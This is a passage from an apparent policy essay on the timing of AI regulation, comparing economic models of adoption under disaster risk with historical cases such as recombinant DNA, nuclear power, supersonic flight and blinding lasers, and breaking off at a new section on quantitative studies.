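Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, studied how quickly an economy should adopt a technology such as generative AI. In their model, each sector uses either a safe old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may cause a disaster by turning out to have harmful uses in many sectors, and the more powerful it has become, the more harm it does. Some sectors can then go back to the old technology, but others cannot.

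People in this model learn by waiting, because each year without a disaster makes them think it a little less likely that one will ever happen. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, people initially put the chance of a disaster at 20%, and a disaster, if one is coming, would take 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without one, their estimate falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%.

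A sector should adopt the new technology when:

this year's gain > μ × λ × η × (loss if stuck)

Here μ is the currently estimated probability that a disaster will ever happen, λ is the rate per year at which it would arrive, and η is the probability that the sector couldn't switch back. The loss if stuck is the present value of all future harm, adjusted for what each technology would produce. The case for delay in this model comes entirely from irreversible adoption, because if every sector could switch back, η would be zero and each should adopt the new technology as soon as it was more productive.

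Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster improvement in a technology can be a reason to delay adopting it, because a sector that cannot stop using it suffers harm that grows as the technology improves. At their discount rate of 4% a year, harm that starts at 1 a year and grows by 2.6% a year forever has a present value of about 71, but if it grows by 3.8%, the present value is 500. Faster growth also moves more of the technology's benefits into the distant future, so a short delay sacrifices a smaller share of them.

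In the example, the best time to full adoption is about 40 years if the technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%. Adoption should start slowly and speed up as disaster comes to seem less likely.

Those dates depend on the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. The 3.8% growth rate is very close to the 4% discount rate, and in this model the best level of adoption falls to zero as the two rates meet. Early on, faster growth can favour quicker adoption, because the new technology overtakes the old one sooner. The result also depends on a disaster doing more harm than the technology does good. Acemoglu and Lensman add that faster adoption might be best if regulation could prevent misuse.

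Companies left to themselves adopt the technology too early, because they bear only part of the harm. They may also adopt it in the wrong sectors first. For example, a social media platform could profit from spreading disinformation, even if this were disastrous for a democracy. A tax on each sector equal to the expected harm that its companies ignore would solve this, but the government would need detailed knowledge of every sector.

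A cruder policy is to keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until a set date and let companies in other sectors decide whether to adopt it. Acemoglu and Lensman call this a regulatory sandbox, though it differs from the supervised trials called sandboxes in the EU. They prove that some version of it is always better than no regulation when companies ignore part of the harm. Officials can find that version only if they know which sectors are most dangerous, so even this policy requires regulatory capacity.

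In this model, if the disaster would take 50 years to arrive on average instead of 20, the danger in any one year is lower, so more sectors should adopt the technology at the same level of belief in a disaster. But people also learn less from each year without a disaster. After 20 such years, their belief falls from 20% to only about 14%. In the extreme case, where everyone knows that the danger can't arise before 2060, a safe year in 2050 is no evidence that the technology is safe.

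### When people learn only by using a technology

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about a technology's harms at the same speed however much they use it. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and compares it with learning by doing, in which people discover harms only by using the technology.

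His model has two periods. In the first, a government chooses how widely to allow AI. Each unit of use brings a benefit b and, if AI is harmful, a larger damage d. If AI is harmful, wider use makes it more likely that the government finds out before the second period. Full use reveals the truth for certain, while no use reveals nothing. If the government can reverse its decision, it should allow full use when:

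b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b > 0

In this formula, μ is the chance that AI is harmful, and δ is the weight the government gives to the second period. The first part, b − μd, is the expected result of using AI now. The rest is the benefit of continuing to use it if it proves safe. Suppose b is 1, d is 4 and δ is 0.9. A government that ignored the value of learning would allow AI only if the chance of harm was below 25%, while one that counted it would allow AI up to about 39%, accepting an expected loss at first to find out whether AI is safe.

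Gans examines how the chance to learn changes the best level of AI use in the first period. A government is "optimistic" here if, given what it already knows, it expects AI to do more good than harm.

| | Use is reversible | Use is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Learning by doing | Use AI more | Optimistic: use it less. Pessimistic: possibly use it more |
| Lab learning | No change | Optimistic: use it less. Pessimistic: no change |

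A pause is therefore cautious only if people can learn something during it. Gans thinks learning in the lab works well for products such as medicines, where a trial closely resembles real use. It works less well for AI when the effects depend on how people respond. A new social media algorithm might look harmless in a short test and still change behaviour once millions of people use it.

When people can learn about a harm by using the technology, an early restriction would prevent them from gathering some of the evidence needed to judge that restriction. Learning by doing is a much worse way to find out whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, and it helps little with dangers from systems that don't exist yet.

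Gans worries that even the prospect of regulation can slow useful adoption, and cites a study of patents on medical implants. He favours investing in the ability to limit harm, which he calls a form of insurance. The better a government can limit the damage, the less it gains from rushing AI into use to discover its harms.

One of his examples is a digital library of authentic documents with time stamps that nobody can alter. If AI forgeries later made it hard to trust historical records, people could check them against the library. Someone has to build it before the forgeries spread, because nobody can add an honest 2024 time stamp in 2050. But a government can build most kinds of regulatory capacity later if it has enough warning.

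### Advance restrictions and liability after harm

Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, compares several ways of dealing with a technology once people know it is harmful. Scientists can work on two competing designs, either of which may be harmful, and people learn about each design by using it. When one proves harmful, the government can choose among four policies. Gans ranks them from worst to best:

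1. *A ban on research* into the harmful design. Companies keep using the existing version, which does more harm than good.
2. *A ban on use.* This prevents the harm, but nobody has a reason to improve the design until its benefits outweigh its harms.
3. *A tax* equal to the known harm. Companies use the design only if it has improved enough to be worth the tax.
4. *Liability after harm.* Companies must also consider the harm that the other design might do, although nobody has confirmed it yet.

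Taxes and liability do well because they adjust to what people discover, whereas a ban applies equally to a crude version of a design and a much better one. Gans finds that more research on the harmful design is sometimes worthwhile, because an improved version could do more good than harm.

The bans in this comparison respond to confirmed harms. A ban on a suspected harm could also prohibit the wrong thing, so for ordinary harms the comparison overstates the case for bans.

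Gans's model supports relying on liability for most products, but not for a system that could kill millions of people. The model assumes that a sufficiently improved technology would be worth its harm, and Gans says the case for prohibition becomes stronger if it would not. Companies in the model also can't pay more in damages than the technology has earned, so liability deters the largest harms too weakly. A catastrophe would do more harm than even an improved technology is worth, and more than the company could pay for.

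### Speed limits, risk ceilings and pilots

In 2026, researchers used several models to look for policies between a ban and no regulation. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) allow for learning both by doing and by waiting. In their model, a company decides how far to scale up a technology and can't scale it back down. The company may know more than the regulator and may not bear all the harm.

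Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an *adaptive speed limit*, in which the regulator caps the scale of the technology and revises the cap as evidence comes in. The cap is the scale the regulator would choose if it ran the company itself. A better-informed company may decide to go slower, and they prove that this never makes society worse off on average. They conclude that the speed limit gives the best guaranteed result when the regulator doesn't know how the company learns or exactly what it wants. Slower scaling also leaves more time to build institutions and develop safety measures.

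An adaptive speed limit is a prescriptive rule, and a government needs regulatory capacity to run it. Officials must measure the technology's scale, interpret new evidence and move the cap, so a computing threshold that stays unchanged in a statute for ten years isn't an adaptive limit.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks whether a regulator could promise to limit both danger and delay. (Gan and Gans are different economists.) The model covers a period that would last 18 months at full speed, during which AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at virtually everything. The regulator caps the monthly risk of catastrophe and allows at most 12 months of delay, so that a rival doesn't catch up.

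Without protection, the final system would be about 57 times too dangerous, so safety research has to halve the danger nearly six times. Under the model's main assumptions, each halving takes 2.9 months even if the company devotes all its computing power to safety. The work therefore takes at least 17 of the 30 months available. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can keep both promises.

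One solution is to work only on safety at first and then develop the technology along its original path. Because computing power quadruples each year in the model, a company that starts a year late needs only an eighth of its computing power, instead of half, to follow that path. Under the main assumptions, customers lose the least when the company works only on safety for the first 7.5 months, which reduces the value they receive over five years by 4.1%.

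Gan based the model's numbers on the AI Futures Project's judgments, so they are no more reliable than those judgments. The model's reasoning about timing is more useful. Safety research done later may be more productive, but it can't protect anyone from a danger that has already arrived. If the danger is decades away, waiting exposes people to little risk in the meantime, so the model gives less reason to start early than if the danger were imminent.

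*Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) reaches a similar result for climate policy. Waiting can be best when people learn fast and the climate changes slowly, while slow learning and fast tipping points favour early action.

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) studies companies deciding whether to adopt AI. A company can deploy it now at a large cost that it can't recover, wait, or pay a small amount for a pilot. Waiting and piloting both leave the company free to decide later, but only a pilot makes it better at using AI if it does deploy. Building regulatory capacity is the government's equivalent of a pilot.

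*Pilot Early, Commit Late* cites a warning that a sequence of decisions creates a real option only if the later choice is genuine and the possible loss is limited. By that standard, a testing institute would not create a real option if no official could act on its findings, or if its existence made heavy regulation inevitable.

### An illustrative calculation

This example uses illustrative numbers to compare capacity with an early rule. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a harm that would cost 100 if unchecked, and that the harm would come soon enough that discounting doesn't matter.

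- *A rule now* costs 10 and has an even chance of missing its target. The expected cost is 10 + 0.2 × 0.5 × 100 = 20, the same as never doing anything.
- *Capacity now* costs 1 and lets the government write a correct rule for 10 if the harm appears. The expected cost is 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.
- *Waiting without capacity* means paying 60 if the harm appears, partly for the damage and partly for a hasty response. The expected cost is 0.2 × 60 = 12.

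Capacity has by far the lowest expected cost, and it still beats waiting under some pessimistic assumptions about government. If capacity worked only half the time, so that the government still had a one-in-two chance of paying 60, the expected cost would be 8. If officials always imposed the rule, as libertarians fear, the cost would be 11, still slightly less than waiting. But if a needless rule cost 20 instead of 10, the total would rise to 19, more than the cost of waiting. The libertarian objection therefore depends on both how likely an unnecessary rule is and how much harm it does.

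### The same calculation with the harm 30 years away

Now suppose everyone knows that the harm, if it comes, will come in year 30. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a cost in year 30 counts for about 41% of the same cost today. Capacity still cuts the bill from 60 to 10, which saves 10 on average, but that saving is now worth only about 4.1 today.

Meanwhile, the government has to maintain the capacity. At 1 a year for 30 years, this costs 19.8 in present value, almost five times the saving. To break even, upkeep would have to cost about 0.2 a year. The government could instead build the capacity in year 25 and maintain it for the last five years, which would provide the same protection at a present value of 2.2.

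| Policy | Expected cost, harm soon | Expected cost, harm in year 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Rule now | 20 | 14.1 |
| Capacity now | 3 | 20.6 |
| Waiting without capacity | 12 | 4.9 |
| Capacity in the last five years | Not possible | 3.0 |

Building capacity now goes from the cheapest policy to the most expensive when the capacity must be maintained for 30 years instead of five, mainly because of the extra upkeep. Even without discounting, upkeep would cost 5 over five years and 30 over 30 years, and the capacity would save 10 in either case.

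Higher stakes don't change which schedule is better either. If the harm were a thousand times worse, capacity would be well worth having on either schedule, but starting in year 25 would still cost about a ninth as much as starting now. Winter and Bullock's argument, which relies on a small chance of averting disaster, therefore can't justify building capacity decades ahead.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) argues that if transformative AI arrives only in 2050, the cost of having prepared in the 2020s appears to be some early investment in staff, testing and monitoring. It also warns that this reasoning, taken to extremes, can justify almost any level of spending.

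The fact that a risk is distant therefore doesn't by itself favour regulating early. The case for early regulation has to rest on its very low cost, uncertainty about when the harm will occur, or the technology becoming entrenched before the harm occurs.

### What could justify starting early

Some kinds of capacity cost little to maintain. Once officials have settled who is in charge in a crisis, for example, they can keep that plan current for little money. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) argues that states need to know, well before a crisis, who will act and with what authority, resources and expertise. It also argues that governments can define the capabilities they need across many possible futures, even though they can't accurately rank the risks.

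Larger bodies can pass the test too. If the harm in the example would cost $100 billion, the break-even upkeep of 0.2 is about $200 million a year, which would pay for a sizeable testing institute. An institute that costs 1 a year can also pass if it prevents 0.8 of present harm each year, because its net cost is then 0.2.

If the date of harm is uncertain, the cheap option of waiting until year 25 to start no longer works. Suppose the 20% chance of harm is spread evenly over the next 30 years. Five-sixths of the risk then falls before year 25, so a late start misses most of it. The chance of harm in any one year is about 0.67%, and capacity saves 50 when the harm occurs, so capacity is worth paying about 0.33 a year for. That is more than the 0.2 for a known date but well below 1.

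More generally, capacity that costs 1 a year pays for itself in any year when the chance of harm is above 2%. Some forecasts are higher. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gives a 62% chance of a major AI-driven disaster by the end of 2050, which averages roughly 2.6% a year. Capacity wouldn't help with every such disaster, but on that forecast starting early looks reasonable because harm might come soon.

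A government that could count on five years' warning of a danger would not need to act earlier, but someone has to be watching for the warning. According to *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, the UK's National Security Risk Assessment excludes emerging risks more than two years away. A government that relied on it alone would learn of the danger too late to carry out a plan that takes five years.

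Entrenchment can justify an early step even when everyone knows the date. Suppose that unless the government acts by year ten, people will depend on the technology so heavily that even a well-designed rule will cost 40 instead of 10. Capacity built in year 25 would then save only 1.6 and cost 2.2, so it would no longer be worth building. A single step today that kept the cost of the later rule low, such as a law requiring companies to record where advanced chips go, would be worth up to 1.9.

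In this case, higher stakes do favour starting now, because waiting permanently removes an option. But 1.9 is far less than the 10 that a prescriptive rule costs in the example. On these numbers, entrenchment justifies a low-cost measure that keeps control possible. A full set of rules would be justified only if the harm were much larger or the cost of waiting rose much more steeply.

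## What happened when other technologies were regulated early or late

Any economic model of early regulation needs assumptions about how often early rules miss their target and how much they cost to correct. In several cases with past technologies, governments controlled a danger they barely understood, and in one they regulated the wrong machines.

In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Edward Parson, a professor of environmental law, reviews about forty years of attempts to manage environmental and safety risks. He judges each risk by how well people understand the danger (*knowledge conditions*) and whether they have the legal, political and technical means to act on it (*control conditions*). Parson agrees with Collingridge that the two often conflict, but finds that strength in one can make up for weakness in the other.

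### Which risks governments have managed well

Parson describes three types of risk that governments have mostly managed well and three that have given them trouble.

| Type of risk | Examples | Knowledge conditions | Control conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Managed well:** new technology, familiar harm | Pollution from new engines and factories | Good: people can measure the pollutants and know what they do | Fair: industry resists, but governments have proven tools |
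| **Managed well:** complex systems with precaution built in | Nuclear power, airlines, electricity grids | Weak: serious failures are rare and have complicated causes | Strong: a few expert operators, and wide support for strict safety |
| **Managed well:** dangerous research | Gene splicing, experiments on flu viruses, particle colliders | Very weak: nobody has done the experiment before | Very strong: funders can halt the work |
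| **Hard:** newly discovered way of causing harm | Smog, acid rain, damage to the ozone layer | Weak at first: scientists disagree | Weak: the product is already in wide use |
| **Hard:** harm that depends on how people respond | Smartphones, genetic enhancement of children | Weak: nobody can predict the behaviour | Weak: officials must police many users |
| **Hard:** weakly defined technology | AI, nanotechnology, synthetic biology | Weak: one name covers many different activities | Weak: rules easily cover the wrong things |

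Most of the successes involved familiar harms. If a new engine burns fuel, chemists already know what its exhaust will contain, even if the engine works in an unprecedented way. People who want controls still tend to lose the first political fights. They usually win later, as the pollution grows and engineers show that cleaner equipment is affordable. Parson warns that this delay is acceptable only if the environment can tolerate the damage and nothing collapses suddenly in the meantime.

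Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases that damaged the ozone layer, were old products that people had thought harmless. In the 1970s, two chemists worked out how CFCs destroy ozone. Their finding threatened an established industry, and honest scientific doubt became mixed up with commercial lobbying. Parson concludes that a newly discovered way of causing harm predicts trouble better than a new technology does.

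He places AI among the weakly defined technologies, along with cloning and fracking. Legislators who tried to ban cloning and stem-cell research drew clumsy boundaries that researchers easily avoided. The description still fits AI as a whole, but it fits the training of the largest models less well. Only a few companies do that, in a few very large data centres, so a regulator would find them about as easily as nuclear power stations. But nuclear regulators also benefit from a near-universal belief that their industry needs strict control, which AI regulators lack.

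### Recombinant DNA

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. Around 1971, the biologist Paul Berg's group at Stanford University was planning to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other researchers were alarmed, and the group agreed to hold off. The pause didn't achieve much because, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, unforeseen breakthroughs soon overtook it, including a discovery by Berg's student Janet Mertz that made the technique much simpler.

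In 1974, Berg and other leading biologists published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to postpone certain experiments. They knew very little about the danger. *A Controversy On Tape* lists some of the questions nobody could answer with confidence, such as whether the altered organisms could threaten public health. That October, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American medical research, set up an advisory committee, according to a National Academies chronology.

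The scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, joined by lawyers, doctors and journalists. *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* recounts that they agreed researchers should build containment into the design of each experiment and match it to the estimated risk as closely as possible. A harmless experiment would need only ordinary laboratory practice, while a riskier one would need a sealed laboratory or a weakened bacterium that couldn't survive outside the lab.

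NIH turned these principles into guidelines in June 1976. They were binding only on NIH-funded researchers, but the Congressional Research Service (1982) reported that other federal agencies soon adopted them and that most companies complied voluntarily. The guidelines prohibited some experiments, including any deliberate release of an altered organism into the environment.

By 1978 it was clear that the guidelines were stricter than they needed to be, and NIH finished a revision that December. Although the guidelines were fairly flexible, changing them took a lot of work. NIH's director, Donald Fredrickson, recalled a joke telegram celebrating "the end of a long struggle" (Fredrickson, in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*). NIH eventually went as far as exempting experiments with *E. coli* K-12, the strain that researchers used most (Fredrickson's diary on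 the exemption of *E. coli*).

People often cite this case as a model of early regulation, and it deserves some of that reputation because the pause was short, the rules came before any accident, and NIH loosened them within three years. It is weaker evidence that the rules prevented a disaster. Parson points out that when people know this little, a risk assessment may be mostly a ritual, and the decision to proceed may be a gamble that happened to turn out well. If the experiments were never dangerous, the guidelines prevented nothing, though they also burdened researchers fairly little.

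### Civil nuclear power

The United States regulated nuclear power before the industry existed. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies own reactors under license from the Atomic Energy Commission, and the country's first full-scale civilian nuclear power station opened three years later. Officials knew that an accident could be terrible, but not how likely one was. A 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory study for the commission estimated that a worst-case accident could kill 3,400 people.

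Congress and the regulators revised the rules for nuclear power many times, at first mostly by tightening them. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated the industry, so Congress broke it up in 1974 and gave licensing to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the new commission added many requirements, some of which applied to plants already under construction. In 1989 it simplified licensing by creating a single licence to build and run a plant. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the commission to overhaul its rules and decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months.

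Parson counts nuclear power as a remarkable safety success. Three Mile Island exposed the public to so little radiation that the projected number of deaths is zero. He also puts projected deaths from public radiation exposure at zero for the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan, although he attributes about fifty deaths to the evacuation. Japanese authorities have since certified more than 2,000 deaths in the prefecture as indirect results of the disaster, many of them linked to evacuation. Chernobyl, the worst accident, killed about 35 people soon afterwards, and a United Nations-backed estimate projects about 4,000 further deaths from cancer. By comparison, pollution from coal-fired power stations killed an estimated 13,200 Americans in 2010 alone.

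Winter and Bullock treat the same industry as a warning against overregulation. They say that strict rules kept nuclear power from being cost-effective, and that hundreds of thousands of people have probably died early from air pollution that cheap nuclear power could have prevented.

Both accounts could be right, because they count different deaths. If the rules kept enough coal plants running to cause a tenth of the 2010 deaths, or 1,320 a year, the total would equal the projected toll of Chernobyl in just over three years. Parson allows that the industry may have built in more precaution than it needed. A nuclear regulator gets blamed for a reactor accident but not for the coal burned instead, so it has much more reason to tighten its rules than to loosen them.

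The size of this effect is uncertain, because Winter and Bullock give no data for their estimate and nuclear construction in the United States had other problems. Electricity demand grew more slowly in the 1970s, and high interest rates made large plants expensive to finance. The two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia had the simpler licence but still opened about seven years late, in 2023 and 2024, at more than twice their original budget. An unfinished design and the main contractor's bankruptcy were partly responsible.

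### Home recording and the early internet

When people copied music from one cassette to another, each copy sounded worse than the last, so record companies mostly tolerated it. In 1987, Sony introduced Digital Audio Tape, which could make perfect copies. Record companies feared that nobody would buy music any more, but Congress didn't want to expose millions of ordinary listeners to lawsuits. Authors Alliance's *I Made You a Mixtape (Secs. 1001–1010)* (2026) describes the compromise, the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992:

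- Manufacturers had to build in a system that allowed copies of an original but blocked copies of those copies.
- They also paid 2% of each recorder's price, with a minimum of $1 and a maximum of $8, into a fund for musicians, record labels and publishers.
- In return, consumers could copy music for their own use without fear of a lawsuit.

The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 applied only to machines whose main purpose was recording music. General-purpose computers were exempt. Within a few years people were using them to copy CDs, but Congress never extended the law to cover them. A blank disc for a music recorder was physically the same as one for a computer but cost far more, partly because of the Act's levy. When the record companies tried to bring portable MP3 players under the Act, a federal appeals court ruled that the players didn't meet the law's definition of a digital audio recording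 device. The royalty fund held more than $5 million in 2000 and had paid out everything by 2015.

Winter and Bullock use the Act to show how badly governments predict technology. Authors Alliance instead blames Congress for not studying the technology first. Any device that handles digital data can handle digital music, and Authors Alliance says any technologist could have told Congress so in 1992. If that is right, the Act failed for lack of regulatory capacity, and better advice might have prevented this.

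This is only partly convincing. An engineer in 1992 would have known that a computer could copy music in principle. But a single CD held more data than most home computers could store, and machines that could write CDs cost thousands of dollars. Good advisers could have warned Congress that the definition might easily fail, but they probably couldn't have said when. It's also unclear whether Congress would have listened, since the law was largely a deal between the music and electronics industries.

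The Act did little damage, however, because Digital Audio Tape was never popular with consumers anyway and the levy was small. But its ban on bypassing the copying controls was the first of its kind in US copyright law, and Congress adopted a much broader version in 1998.

Congress had done better with the Copyright Act of 1976, which protects works in any medium "now known or later developed". Authors Alliance praises how well the law anticipated later technology and credits the long expert study behind it. Dickinson and Frazier are less impressed, since courts have struggled to apply it to works that people make with AI. Even so, the law worked for half a century of new media before this problem arose, which is a good argument for writing general definitions and consulting experts first.

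Winter and Bullock say the US government's approach to the early internet holds up better in hindsight than the 1992 Act. In 1997 the Clinton administration announced that the private sector should lead and that governments should avoid undue restrictions on electronic commerce. Online business then grew very fast, and American companies came to dominate it.

But the government did make some important early choices about the internet. In 1996, Congress made it a crime to send "indecent" material to children online, and the Supreme Court struck down most of that ban a year later. Another part of the law, known as Section 230, survived and protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. Companies built their businesses around this protection, and Congress has made only one major change to it, in 2018. By 2025, Congress still hadn't passed a general law on consumer privacy.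 Leaving the internet mostly alone helped it grow, but gave companies and users decades to become attached to practices that are now hard to change.

### Supersonic flight over land

An aircraft that flies faster than sound creates shock waves, which people on the ground hear as a sonic boom. From 1956 into the 1960s, US government agencies studied the effects by flying military jets over American cities, including St Louis in 1961 and Oklahoma City in 1964. The booms shook buildings and broke windows. According to NASA, the tests in those two cities left no doubt that the public didn't fully support routine booms. In 1973 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned civilian aircraft from flying faster than sound over the United States without special permission.

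The regulators knew what harm sonic booms did because they had tested them on people. But they didn't know how quiet a boom had to be for the public to accept it, and they couldn't monitor booms well enough to enforce a noise limit, so they banned supersonic speed instead. The FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) explains that the regulators never objected to speed itself. They foresaw that aircraft might one day fly supersonically without a boom reaching the ground, and they created the special permits partly so that a manufacturer could demonstrate it.

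The demonstration took more than fifty years. The FAA asked for information on new supersonic aircraft in 1986, proposed take-off and landing noise limits for them in 1990, and withdrew the proposal in 1994 because it wanted more research. It proposed limits again in 2020, then turned to negotiating an international standard. None of these efforts would have lifted the ban on supersonic flight over land.

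On 10 February 2025, Boom Supersonic flew a test aircraft faster than sound without an audible boom on the ground. It used Mach cutoff, in which the pilot chooses a speed and altitude at which the atmosphere bends the shock waves away before they reach the surface. In June that year, President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban. The agency published its proposal in June 2026. It would let an aircraft fly at any speed as long as the pressure from its boom stayed below 0.11 pounds per square foot at ground level, compared with nearly 2 for Concorde.

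The ban was still in force on 25 August 2026, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). A bill that would also end it passed the House of Representatives in March and then went to the Senate (Office of Rep. Troy Nehls). Even after a repeal, the FAA would need to set take-off and landing noise limits before airlines could use new supersonic aircraft.

The ban's critics had long wanted a rule of this kind. Dourado and Hammond (2016), in *Make America Boom Again*, proposed replacing the ban with a noise standard. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Congress should legalize supersonic flight* says that without the ban, people might well be flying around the world at supersonic speeds today. It notes that airliners are now slower than the Boeing 707 was in 1958.

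The 1973 US ban on supersonic flight over land may have held back supersonic airliners, but it was not the only obstacle. The US government started its own supersonic airliner programme in 1963 and cancelled it in 1971, before the ban, because of high costs and slow development, according to the FAA's history of supersonic flight. Concorde could fly supersonically over the Atlantic, where the ban didn't apply, but few airlines bought it. The critics' strongest argument is that the ban removed any reason to develop a quieter aircraft, because even a silent one would have been illegal on most domestic routes.

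### Blinding laser weapons

In October 1995, governments meeting in Vienna agreed to ban laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. The ban is a protocol to a 1980 treaty on conventional weapons and took effect in 1998. Sweden and Switzerland had raised the issue in 1986, and the International Committee of the Red Cross then brought together military, medical and legal experts to study it.

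The ban came before wide use, but only just. The US Army was developing a rifle-mounted laser, and a Chinese state company had begun marketing a blinding weapon that year. The United States had opposed a ban until shortly before the conference and cancelled the rifle-mounted system soon afterwards.

This case posed hardly any knowledge problem, because doctors already knew what lasers do to eyes and blinding people was the purpose of the weapon. In Parson's terms, the weapon was a new technology with a familiar way of causing harm. Control was also easier than it would have been ten years later, because no army yet depended on the weapon.

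Negotiators also kept the ban on blinding lasers narrow. It doesn't cover lasers that measure distance or guide bombs, even if they blind someone by accident, and it allows weapons that dazzle people temporarily. Armies could therefore accept it without giving up anything they already relied on. Governments haven't needed to revise the protocol, and blinding lasers have not become a normal weapon of war. They might not have become one even without the ban, since soldiers have other ways to disable an enemy.

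A narrow ban doesn't always hold. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, recall that the Biological Weapons Convention took effect in March 1975, a month after the Asilomar meeting. The Soviet Union joined the convention but secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme for years. The convention has no system of inspections.

### Why some rules changed and others did not

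| Case | First major rule | What people knew then | What happened to the rule | When people expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | 1976 guidelines | Very little about the health risks | NIH relaxed it within three years | At once, from a laboratory accident |
| Nuclear power | 1954 licensing law | Accidents could be catastrophic, but nobody knew the odds | Officials tightened it often and simplified it slowly | As soon as reactors were running |
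| Home digital recording | 1992 Act | Digital copies were perfect | Computers made it irrelevant | Within a few years |
| Early internet | 1996 law protecting websites | Little about how people would use it | Congress made one major change, in 2018 | Some harms at once, while others were unforeseen |
| Supersonic flight | 1973 ban | People hated sonic booms | The FAA proposed repeal in 2026 | As soon as airliners flew overland |
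| Blinding lasers | 1995 protocol | The weapon would blind people | Governments have kept it unchanged | Within a few years |

An agency's power to revise its rules quickly is useful only if officials have a reason to use it. NIH could rewrite its recombinant DNA guidelines without asking Congress, which fits Dickinson and Frazier's view that statutes are hard to change. The supersonic ban was also an agency regulation, but the FAA left it in place for more than fifty years.

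The biologists gave NIH a reason to change its guidelines. Most of their experiments continued under the rules, so evidence about whether altered bacteria were dangerous kept accumulating, and the biologists were active, well organised and keen to change the rules. The ban on supersonic flights over land, by contrast, removed the market for them, so few companies developed aircraft that could have shown the ban to be unnecessary, and few lobbied against it. The ban therefore prevented most of the experience that could have justified lifting it, which is a serious problem for any early prohibition on AI development that is meant to be temporary.

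Rules also hold up better when they target the harm itself rather than something that usually accompanies it. The FAA set a speed limit to control noise, and Congress regulated recorders to control copying. Both rules failed once people could fly fast without a boom or copy without a recorder. The Asilomar principle tied precautions to the estimated risk, so they could be relaxed as the estimates fell. The laser protocol bans weapons designed to cause permanent blindness, and advances in laser technology don't make that description outdated.

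A rule that names the harm is harder to enforce, however, because somebody has to measure that harm. The FAA couldn't measure it for sonic booms in 1973, so a speed limit was a reasonable choice at the time. The mistake was to keep the limit for so long without a deadline for reviewing it. The agency now says that its planned permanent standard will include periodic review. Parson similarly recommends that when a government adopts a control under deep uncertainty, officials should be able to tighten it, loosen it or change what it covers. This means giving more power to technical experts and less to elected legislators.

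This evidence comes from a handful of cases, and people chose most of them because they already knew the outcomes. Winter and Bullock picked the Audio Home Recording Act as an example of failed prediction. Lindsey (2026) examines the failure of Britain's Red Flag Acts, the laws behind Howell's man with a flag, for lessons about AI regulation. A writer who wanted to defend early rules could pick blinding lasers instead. Early rules that worked are also easy to overlook, because people rarely write about accidents that a rule prevented.

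It is also impossible to observe what would have happened without the rule. Parson's death tolls show that nuclear power has been safe under strict regulation, but not how safe it would have been with half as many rules. The cases are therefore more useful for showing how a rule can fail than for estimating how often early rules fail.

### Whether any of these harms was decades away

None of the main rules responded to a danger that people thought was decades away. The biologists at Asilomar were worried about experiments they were planning to do that year, and the FAA already knew about sonic booms. The laser protocol was early compared with the use of the weapon, but prototypes existed. Winter and Bullock think that rigid, detailed rules for nuclear weapons would probably have been foolish before anyone was developing them. These cases don't test restrictions on AI systems that nobody yet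 knows how to build.

Some of these technologies also had more distant risks, which people mostly left for later. Nuclear waste, for example, stays dangerous for thousands of years. Governments have been very careful about reactor accidents, but Parson lists waste disposal among the most serious unresolved risks of nuclear power.

Climate change is the clearest example of a distant harm that scientists saw coming. According to Parson, they had known the basic mechanism for more than a century and had confirmed its potential importance two or three decades before governments took up the issue. Knowledge improved during the delay, but the world also built more power stations, roads and factories that depended on fossil fuels. This supports the warning about entrenchment, but it is less useful as a guide to handling a danger whose mechanism is still unknown.

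Governments did better with the ozone layer, where scientists also expected much of the damage to come decades later. The United States banned most aerosol sprays containing CFCs in 1978, before anyone had measured a clear loss of ozone. In 1987, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve production of the main CFCs, and in 1990 they agreed to phase them out completely. The treaty requires regular scientific reviews and lets its members tighten existing limits without negotiating a new treaty. The protocol is probably the best precedent for acting early on a distant harm with a rule that can change. But it is a limited precedent for AI systems that don't exist yet, because CFCs were already building up in the atmosphere when governments restricted them, and chemists had already identified the gases and explained how they did damage.

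The best precedent for building capacity is the committee that NIH set up in 1974. Some people were already asking whether gene splicing would eventually lead to the genetic engineering of humans, but the early debate was mostly about laboratory safety and cancer viruses, and the committee spent its first years on those problems. By the time doctors wanted to try gene therapy on patients, it had a decade of experience. In 1985 it published guidance on what they should consider before starting, and the first approved trial began in 1990. Because the committee had been useful throughout those 16 years, nobody had to create a new body for gene therapy or keep one idle until it was needed.

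## What studies measure about the cost and revision of rules

Quantitative studies cover hundreds of rules or thousands of products, including many obscure ones, so they show better than famous cases what a typical rule costs and how often officials change one. Most examine binding rules or legal liability in established industries such as phone apps and medical devices. Very few deal with AI, and even fewer measure regulatory capacity.

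### Phone apps under Europe's data protection law

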